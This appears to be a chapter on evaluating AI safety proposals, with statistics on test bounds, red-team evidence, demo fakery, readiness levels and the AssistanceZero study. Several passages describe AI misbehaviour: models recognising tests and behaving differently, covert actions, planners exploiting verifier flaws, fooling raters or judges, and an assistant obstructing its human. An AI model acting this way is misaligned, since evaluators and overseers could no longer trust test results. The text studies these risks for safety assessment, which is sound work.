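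Later work supports ARC Prize's findings. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the two-module hierarchy and kept the repeated refinement. Her single network had 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats it as settled that the split into two modules is not the main reason for HRM's performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures and found that those that reuse their own output improved steadily over 16 steps, while the others stayed flat.

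A safety proposal depends more on a correct explanation than a product does, because people use the explanation to predict how the design will behave at a larger scale. An easy way to test the explanation for the gated planner would be to replace the verifier with a crude filter that blocks any plan containing a word such as "explosive". If the filter also made no errors on the 3,000 plans, the plans were too easy to show whether the verifier's mathematics makes any difference.

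### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the plans were hard and the definition of harm was sensible. The verifier's clean record still leaves room for some failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

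(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A verifier that failed that often would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. A system that handles 10,000 plans a day could therefore have ten failures a day without contradicting the published result. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

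Even 1 in 1,000 depends on several assumptions, and each can fail.

The bound on missed harm depends on the number of harmful plans tested. "No errors on 3,000 plans" includes harmless plans that the verifier correctly allowed. If only 300 of the plans were harmful, the verifier could have missed harm in at most 300 cases, so the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100.

Whoever scores the test must notice the failures. If the scoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

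The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Test plans are often variations on a few templates, and a verifier that handles one variation will probably handle the next. The usual correction divides the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 120 templates, 25 variations of each and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 plans are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 290. If all the variations of a template always give the same result, there are only 120 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 40.

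The test cases must also represent the cases that the system will meet. Suppose that 1% of real plans involve conflicting instructions from several people, that the simulation contained no such plans, and that the verifier fails on half of them. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the supposed bound. Testing more simulated plans of the same kind would not reveal this, or show what happens once the language model has learned which plans get past the verifier.

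Authors must report every attempt. A verifier that fails on 1 in 1,000 plans has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 plans without a failure. Over twenty separate runs of that size, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. Authors who fix each fault and rerun the same 3,000 plans will eventually get a clean run, even if the verifier still fails on new plans.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

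In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much such a test can change our beliefs. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, so readers can check it.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system, one with a failure rate *p* and a safer one with a fraction *r* of that rate. In most of her examples *r* is a half. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean trials, in favour of the safer system, is

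[(1 − *rp*) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to the gated planner's 3,000 trials, assuming they are independent and representative. The last column gives the number of clean trials needed for a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Rates being compared | Likelihood ratio of 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | over 3 million | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 | about 4,600 |
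| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 1.16 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 1.02 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million | 1.0015 | about 4.6 million |

A test record with no failures is overwhelming evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate above which a clean test can supply the required evidence and below which it cannot. If the limit is 100,000 trials and the evidence only has to double the odds, that rate is about 1 in 72,000.

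A single failure can be evidence for a higher or a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are being compared. Suppose a test of 520 prompts produces one harmful answer. If the system's failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, this result favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because a rate of 1 in 100 should have produced about five harmful answers. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the same result nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a test with no failures would have lowered them by only about 3%. One failure that others can reproduce is enough to refute a claim that the system can never do something.

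Skilled testers can provide strong evidence without huge samples. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 in favour of safety, about the same as 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure when comparing failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns give a ratio of only 7.6. A high success rate therefore does little to recommend a red team unless the team also fails against safe systems. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial.

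To learn how good the testers are, someone has to give them a system with a known fault. The gated planner's designers could plant flaws in copies of the verifier and count how many an outside team finds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build systems like this for reference but almost never report the results. The method assumes that the reference system and the real one react to testing in the same way. A model that behaves differently when tested would violate that assumption.

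The impossibility result depends on Kaur's assumption that a tester can run at most 100,000 trials. Someone testing a verifier in simulation could easily run 10 million. That would be enough trials, but the tester would still need to show that the simulated plans resemble real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, ordinary queries are not attacks, and she concedes that the prompts might still resemble what real attackers write.

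Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new design halves a 1% failure rate, researchers need about 3,700 prompts for each system. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. If a new method "does no worse than the baseline" in a small safety test, the test may have had too few prompts to detect a difference.

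Published reports often omit what a reader would need for these calculations. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not give the number of bad responses, so it lacks the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. In what she describes as a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials.

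### Repeating the experiment

People use "replication" for three quite different checks.

- Rerunning the authors' code is the cheapest. It catches misreported figures and, if the random choices differ, lucky runs. If the code contains a bug, the rerun will faithfully repeat it.
- Reimplementing the method from the paper means writing new code. It avoids most inherited bugs and tests whether the paper describes everything that matters. When it fails, the original authors can blame the new code, sometimes rightly.
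- Testing the claim in a new setting means using other data, other models or other conditions. It bears most directly on whether a system will stay safe. A failure may mean that the original result was wrong, or only that it was narrower than its authors thought.

ARC Prize's work on HRM combined two of these. It built on the HRM developers' code, so it would have inherited any bug in that code, but it used puzzles the developers had never seen. HRM scored 8 points lower on hidden puzzles of the same kind and close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also published its own code and thanked HRM's developers for being responsive.

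New cases can also overturn a result that nobody faked or miscalculated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* at first appeared to show a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the paper drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a study that stopped at seven could have reported a trade-off that was only chance. The paper reports only one run of each model per benchmark, so its figures need repeating too.

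Individual cases like these don't show how often machine-learning results survive each kind of check. Anyone who quotes a "replication rate" should say which check it counts, because nearly all of a field's code could rerun correctly even if few of its results held in new settings.

Without measured rates, a reader has to guess them. Suppose that 95% of sound results and 70% of unsound ones would survive a rerun of the original code, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If 80% of sound results and 20% of unsound ones would survive reimplementation by a team with no stake in the outcome, the ratio is 4. The team's independence matters because people who want a result to hold can keep adjusting their code until it does.

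For the gated planner, the most useful replication would use plans that the authors did not write. An outside team could connect the released verifier to a language model and train the model to get harmful plans approved. If the team had already found flaws planted in other copies of the verifier, a week of failed attempts would be stronger evidence than another 3,000 plans from the authors' simulator.

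## Demonstrations and working prototypes

To find out whether the gated planner's world model predicts anything correctly, somebody has to connect the planner's parts and run them together. An outside team could attack the verifier for a month without learning this. Proposers who have connected and run the parts usually say that they have a prototype, but some proposers say the same when they have only made a video.

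### Four things called a prototype

People use the word for at least four things, which differ in who can run the system and who chooses the cases.

| What the makers offer | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded demonstration | Very little, and nothing at all unless the recording is honest | Editing, failed attempts that the makers left out, a person or another system doing the work |
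| A private system, which only the makers can run | Editing and hand-picked cases, if visitors supply the inputs | What is really producing the answers |
| A testable system, which outsiders can run for themselves | Invented results, and failures common enough for testers to find | Rare failures, new conditions, and behaviour that differs under test |
| A system in ordinary use | Frequent and obvious failure in that use | Harm that is rare, delayed or hard to trace, and what a more capable version would do |

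Neither a recording nor a private system counts as a working prototype, because outsiders cannot test it.

A system can come into ordinary use without being fully testable. Millions of people may use a chatbot through a website while outsiders cannot inspect it or even confirm that it is the same version they tried last week. Its record is good evidence of everyday reliability but poor evidence about the effects of recent changes.

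### Gemini and Reflection 70B

On 6 December 2023, Google promoted its new Gemini model with a filmed demonstration in which the model appears to respond in conversation to live video of a person's hands, at one point identifying a blue duck the person is holding. The next day, according to Business Insider, Google told Bloomberg that it had made the demonstration by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The model had not responded to voice or live video. A note on YouTube disclosed only that delays had been reduced and answers shortened. Google had given a fuller account in a blog post published with the video, as the BBC reported in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, but the chief executive's post about Gemini on X had more than 7 million views.

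Fortune (2023) reported that a Google vice-president, Sissie Hsiao, told a conference a few days later that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and answers were real. Her defence leaves out that somebody had already picked the right moment from the footage and typed a question about it, which the editing hid. Those steps are a large part of the work of following a live scene. The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach to demonstrating Gemini's multimodal capabilities* (2023) later added another video and a statement from one of Gemini's leaders, and concluded that the model had the underlying abilities. Google could therefore probably have built something like the system in the video, but the video was not evidence that it had done so.

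Reflection 70B was a language model that outsiders could test. Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software startup HyperWrite, announced it on 5 September 2024. He had based it on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta gives away, and added a technique for the model to correct its own errors. He called it "the world's top open-source AI model", according to the technology news site VentureBeat (2024). He also said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested, according to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

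Shumer had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The Decoder (2024) reported that within two days Artificial Analysis had tested them and found the model worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights, and gave the firm access to a private copy. VentureBeat reported that this copy did better, but not as well as he had claimed. In a timeline that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, Artificial Analysis said it could not verify exactly what it had been testing. Shumer apologised five days after the launch.

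The argument continued for at least another month. Chaudhary, from the firm that had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores. VentureBeat reported two objections. The head of technology at a company that had hosted the model pointed out that Chaudhary's data showed changes on at least four benchmarks. A Reddit user said that a month was long enough to train a new model to match the claims.

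Tests on the public weights settled in two days a question that no one could settle with the private copy. A reader should therefore rely most on tests of a fixed version that the makers released before testing began. Any version they produce after a bad result is a new system, and its scores can't support the claim made for the old one.

### Readiness levels

Engineers measure a technology's progress on a finer scale. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out nine levels, from basic principles to a system that has worked on a mission. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that each level requires a more realistic test than the one before. The technology must be closer to its final form, connect to more of the system around it, and run in conditions closer to real use.

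Unlike a valve or an antenna, a machine learning system depends on its training data and can fail in ways that stay hidden inside a larger program. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore adapts the technology readiness scale, adding a level 0 and setting requirements for data and review at every level.

| Level | NASA | Lavin and colleagues |
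|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Ideas and mathematics |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample data, which may be synthetic |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Tests in a simulation that closely matches real conditions |
| 3 | Critical function shown to be feasible | Sound, documented prototype code |
| 4 | Part works in the laboratory | Proof of concept on real data from the intended use |
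| 5 | Part or system works in relevant conditions | A capability that other teams can build on |
| 6 | Prototype works end to end in relevant conditions | Product-quality code |
| 7 | Prototype works in operational conditions | Integration with existing systems |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | Final form works in expected conditions |
| 9 | System proven in operation | Deployment, with constant monitoring |

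Lavin and colleagues rate a whole system at the level of its least mature part. The gated planner's verifier succeeded in an experiment on simulated plans, which would put it at level 2 if the simulation closely matched real conditions. Nobody has shown that it does, so level 1 is the safer rating. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review that rated medical studies on a version of this scale, likewise used the lower of two adjacent levels when a report was unclear.

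The rest of the design is less advanced. The planner's designers have published no test of the world model, which leaves it at level 0. They used some definition of harm to score the simulated plans, but they have none that would cover any plan a language model might write. Finishing level 0 requires a sound mathematical formulation, so this part of the design hasn't finished it. Taking the language model from a chatbot that people already use every day would not help much, because GAO's guide calls for a new assessment when a familiar technology is used in a new role.

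The gated planner as a whole is therefore at level 0, and the patent and workshop talk don't change that. The same design could claim level 2 on NASA's scale because it is a formulated concept, so a proposer who quotes a level should name the scale.

In their 2021 preprint, Lavin and colleagues also require a deployed system to return to level 7 or lower after any change to a component. Safety evidence needs the same rule, because a gated planner with a new language model is not the system that people tested.

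### Ability and safety

A high readiness level does not show that a system is safe. According to GAO, a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or determine whether the system will meet its performance goals. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which is about military systems, quotes a national commission's opinion that older test methods are "not sufficient" for AI.

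Better test methods would not remove the main difficulty, which comes from the logic of the two claims:

- Ability: there is at least one case in which the system does the task.
- Safety: there is no case in which the system does harm.

One genuine success proves that a prototype can do its task. One failure hardly affects that claim, since the makers can fix the fault and try again. But no number of harmless runs proves that the prototype is safe, because there is always another case to try, and a single harmful act refutes the safety claim.

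Few people need claims as absolute as these. A delivery company wants a planner that usually works, and it will accept some small risk. Both claims can then be stated as rates, which testers can estimate by counting, but the acceptable rate of failed deliveries is much higher than the acceptable rate of harm. Suppose a prototype of the gated planner handles 100 independent delivery tasks, completes 95 of them and does no harm. Its true completion rate is probably between about 91% and 99%, which is precise enough for most buyers. By the rule of three, its rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, which would be intolerable if the harm were a death.

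A prototype is therefore much stronger evidence that a design can be built than that it is safe. This limit applies less to some designs, because their safety rests on an argument about how they work. One example is the monitor in Soteria, which blocks every step that breaks a written rule.

### AssistanceZero

The assistance game is a long-discussed safety idea that now has a prototype. A person and a machine act in the same surroundings and share a goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The machine has to infer it from what the person does. Both try to maximise

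*J* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; *θ*) ].

Here *R* is the reward at step *t*, which depends on the state *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ and the machine's action *a*ᴿ. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, E is the average over random outcomes, and *θ* describes the goal, which the machine cannot observe.

Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a model can earn a high rating by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on *θ*, the person's true goal, so fooling the person gains nothing. A machine that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Stuart Russell argued in a 2019 book that this approach could be central to keeping a superintelligent machine under human control.

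Earlier researchers had solved only toy versions of the game, usually with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, with Russell as a co-author) moved it to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human player sees a blueprint of a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, while the assistant sees only the grid and what the human does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The players share a score, which rises by one for each block either of them correctly places or removes and falls by one for each mistake.

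AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, which requires knowing the score and what happens next. In Minecraft, the assistant isn't given the goal or what the human will do, so its network learns to predict both, and it plans with those predictions.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated human. They compared it with two assistants built the way companies build language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do, and the other learned to do the same and then to imitate an expert helper.

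| Assistant | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share of the house that the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

They also ran an ablation with a different simulated human, in which the assistant did just as well when they switched off its look-ahead after training. So extra computation during play doesn't fully explain its advantage over the standard learning algorithm they had tried first, which built at most 7% of the house.

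Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They were told nothing about the helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero in one caption as nearly as helpful as the expert, but elsewhere they acknowledge a "sizeable gap", which is a fairer description.

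This is good evidence that people can build an assistant for a game of this size, and that it beats the rivals it was tested against. ICML refereed the paper, and the code and models are public, so anyone can check the work. The experiment tested the safety argument much less. The assistance game is supposed to remove the incentive to deceive that RLHF creates, but the experiment included no assistant trained by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left it out because people would struggle to rate single actions such as a step to the left. The assistant also had little chance to deceive anyone, because the builders had the blueprint and could see every block.

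The researchers tried to get the standard algorithm to help by rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and it built slightly more. They warn in a footnote that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself. The original design discouraged such behaviour because both players shared one reward. This small change, made to improve performance, removed that protection.

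Much about human users is also untested. The simulated human that trained the assistant was based on 18 building sessions by five people. Everyone in the study had one fixed goal, drawn out in front of them, whereas ordinary users change their minds, disagree with each other, and sometimes want things that would hurt somebody else. An assistant that had learned a poor model of people could misread them with great confidence.

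The study also did not involve a capable system. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them. It could not lie in words, copy itself or resist a shutdown, so its failure to do these things is no evidence about an assistant that could. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. They sketch a setup in which chat messages replace the blocks, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant has done the task. This setup would reduce the reward for fooling the user but create a reward for fooling the judge.

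Three papers from 2026 fill some of the gaps. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies the idea to language-model assistants that must decide when to ask a question, but again a language model simulates the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* works through an example with two possible goals and a few blocks. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues prove that a human and an assistant who play repeatedly can approach a benchmark of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn. Over *T* rounds, their average shortfall from the benchmark shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the human also follows the algorithm, which real users may not do.

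### From a small prototype to a large one

Even if a small gated planner worked well and outsiders had tested it thoroughly, a larger one could behave differently for at least three reasons.

A larger model may have abilities that the small one showed no sign of. Suppose a language model must get twenty steps right to carry out a harmful plan. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the plan less than once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore make the ability to complete the plan seem to appear suddenly. Tests of a verifier with the small model would never have included a competent plan of this kind.

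A larger model is also better at finding mistakes in its objective, and can gain more by exploiting them. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans is harmful but gets a very high score and passes the verifier. A small planner that compares ten plans and picks the highest-scoring one will find such a plan about 0.1% of the time. With the same verifier, a planner that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one and choose it for its high score.

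The third reason is that models may recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models are better at recognising tests. A larger successor may therefore recognise a test that a small prototype did not.

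It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with quite different results. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering this awareness shifted models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the shift varied between models. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or deleting reasoning about being tested. But in 2026, Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the written reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects on their answers at most. Models may also behave better because of what they learned about tests in training, without mentioning a test, so reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case.

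A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model might have recognised the test. Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and then behave as well as safe ones, unsafe models pass 57.5% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

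Testers with access to a model's internals can try to stop it from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave this way, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during the test as it did with real users. The method may not work as well on a model that acquired the habit some other way. Outsiders could try it on a prototype with public weights, but not on one they can reach only through a website.

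Testers can also make the test more realistic by giving the prototype real tools and data, which leaves fewer clues that it is being tested. But a capable prototype with more access can do more harm during the test, and in 2026 some test environments that their operators believed were isolated were not.

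## Why a system that has not been built is hard to evaluate

Testers can at least run a prototype, even one that might recognise a test. Most safety proposals offer only a description, from which the reader has to work out how the finished system would behave. One experiment has measured how well specialists do this with much simpler proposals.

### The same ideas before and after implementation

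*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 43 researchers carried out research ideas that specialists in language processing had already scored as written proposals. Specialists had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea on one of them, and spent about 100 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

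| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The first effectiveness score was a prediction, and the second reflected the experimental results. The AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas on the first and slightly lower on the second, although with 43 projects the second difference could be due to chance.

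The average scores for human ideas were steady. But early and late scores for the same idea correlated only weakly in most cases, and for the excitement scores of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Reviewers could therefore be right about the average and still be poor at picking out the good ideas, which is what a funder needs to do.

The researchers could adjust experimental details, and changed about three per idea, but they could not change the method. One researcher was given an idea so vague that they had to invent parts of the method, and Si and colleagues dropped that idea from the study. The table therefore omits it, although being too vague to build is about as bad a result as an idea can have.

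When reviewers had only the written proposals, they tended to assume that a method would work and judge how good it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measures, high running costs and doubtful generality, which they had almost entirely overlooked before. One reviewer found that an elaborate AI idea hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. The plans for six AI ideas also included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

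The sample was small, every idea was a way of prompting a language model, and each had to be carried out within three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, and its successors may write ideas that hold up better when tested. But the reviewers were judging a single technique in their own field, and they would probably do no better with a safety design that has several parts and no results for the whole.

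### Forecasting which idea will win

Predicting which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks is an easier task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 45 pairs of ideas to 25 specialists, with five judging each pair. The majority picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search tool picked the winner in 29.

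A difference of seven pairs could be luck, and the specialists spent only nine minutes on each pair, so this is weak evidence that the AI system was better. It is somewhat stronger evidence that experts find the task hard. They sided with their own majority 75% of the time, which is little more than the 69% that five people tossing coins would average. They were also often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. The same could happen to readers of safety proposals, which can contain a great deal of mathematics.

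On all 1,585 test pairs, which came from published papers, the trained system was right 77% of the time, while leading models without the training did about as well as chance. But on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar figures for pairs from public leaderboards, with 77.1% for a small model after training and 61.1% for GPT-5 without it.

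Newer models forecast better, at least for small changes. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed code change, and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Accuracy depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

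When a reader has only the forecast, a 10-point gain predicted by Opus 5.5 should count as about 8 points, because the actual change rises by 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8, for each unit of predicted change. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, since the predicted change rises by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But any imperfect forecaster appears to underestimate large changes when one starts from the outcomes.

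More reading may not do much to improve forecasts of experimental results. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast the results. Models that did their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than the same models given only the paper and the experimental plans. The study had no human forecasters for comparison and ran each condition only once.

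Opus 5.5 had a running program, the program's current score and the exact code of the change, but it still could not account for half the variation. A reader of the gated planner's paper has none of these for the whole system.

### Components named after the problem

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to call the part G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples, in which a program that files happiness under STATE-OF-MIND looks much less clever when it files happiness under G1073.

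The names in the gated planner can also be replaced with neutral labels. "The verifier blocks every harmful plan, so no harmful plan goes ahead" sounds like a safety argument. Without the names it becomes "G1 blocks every plan for which G2 answers yes, so no such plan goes ahead." The logic is still valid, but it has nothing to do with harm until somebody explains how G2 works. The proposal includes some evidence for G1, from a test on 3,000 plans, but none for G2. It only calls G2 a "world model", a name that would be accurate only if the program could predict the world.

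"Verifier" is easier to read than G1, but Mitchell argues that such terms, even when they are meant only as shorthand, can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She finds the same habit in the names of tests. After programs beat people on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "question answering" in their titles, the press ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

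### Designs that change to meet each objection

Proponents can defend a system against almost any criticism if its description leaves enough details open. One critic might say that the gated planner's world model will sometimes be wrong about long plans. Proponents could answer that the model will report its uncertainty and the verifier will block any plan whose effects are too uncertain. If another critic says that this would block most useful plans, they could answer that operators can loosen the threshold. But a looser threshold would let through the plans that worried the first critic. Each answer is reasonable, but they describe different planners, and nobody has shown that any one planner satisfies both critics.

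McDermott also made fun of this in a section of his paper headed "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". Ireson-Paine's commentary, which borrows the paper's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes its portrait of a researcher who acts as though identifying the faults of version one were the same as having written version two. As a result, nobody does the further research.

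When a description leaves details open, two people can also build different things from it. Bansal and colleagues had two models each implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly identical for 58 of them. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, such as ones that did not specify which extra data to use, and for these the two models in effect ran different experiments. Critics of the gated planner can avoid some of this problem by holding its authors to one dated version, such as the description in the patent, and asking which objections that version addresses.

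### Faults between parts, and unknown costs

Some faults involve more than one part. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans the language model writes contains a hidden chemical danger, and the world model misses one in every 100 such dangers. If the two mistakes are independent, one in every 100,000 plans will be dangerous and get past both.

But the developers may have trained both parts on the same text, and that text may never mention that two cleaning products react. Without that fact, the language model writes the plan and the world model misses the danger. The verifier does not catch it either, because it checks only the predicted effects. In the worst case, every such plan gets through, at a rate of one in 1,000. A reader who has correct error rates for each part from separate tests could still misjudge the pair's error rate by a factor of 100.

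Nobody knows how useful the gated planner would be either, and this affects its safety. If the world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, it gets an entire 30-step plan right only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). A verifier that blocked every plan with a doubtful prediction could stop nearly half of these plans, even though most of the blocked ones would be harmless. A delivery company would soon loosen it or switch it off.

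An unbuilt system also has no failures for anyone to learn from. People have documented many chatbot failures and none from the gated planner in use, but this doesn't count in the planner's favour, because the rule of three sets no limit on the failure rate when there have been no trials. It would be fairer to compare what we know about the planner's faults with what people knew about chatbots' faults before anyone had run one.

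### Rickover's paper reactors

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1950s. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, described it in a 1953 journal editorial, *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*. He wrote that an "academic" reactor is simple, small, cheap and quick to build. It needs very little development, and nobody is building it. A "practical" reactor is large, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, and needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items such as corrosion.

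The copy that circulates as *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953) gives the example of a typical academic design with uranium rods, sealed in metal and surrounded by water at 600 °F, that would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of energy per ton. No rod of that type had yielded more than 4,000. Eight years of work had not produced a metal covering that performed really well in water even at 200 °F, and bare uranium reacts violently with water at 600 °F.

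Rickover also explained why decision-makers hear mostly about academic reactors. Their designers have time to write reports and do not know the real difficulties, so they talk with great confidence. People who are building reactors "speak less and worry more". Funders of AI safety should expect something similar, since people who have not built their design have had more time to write and have run into fewer unexpected problems.

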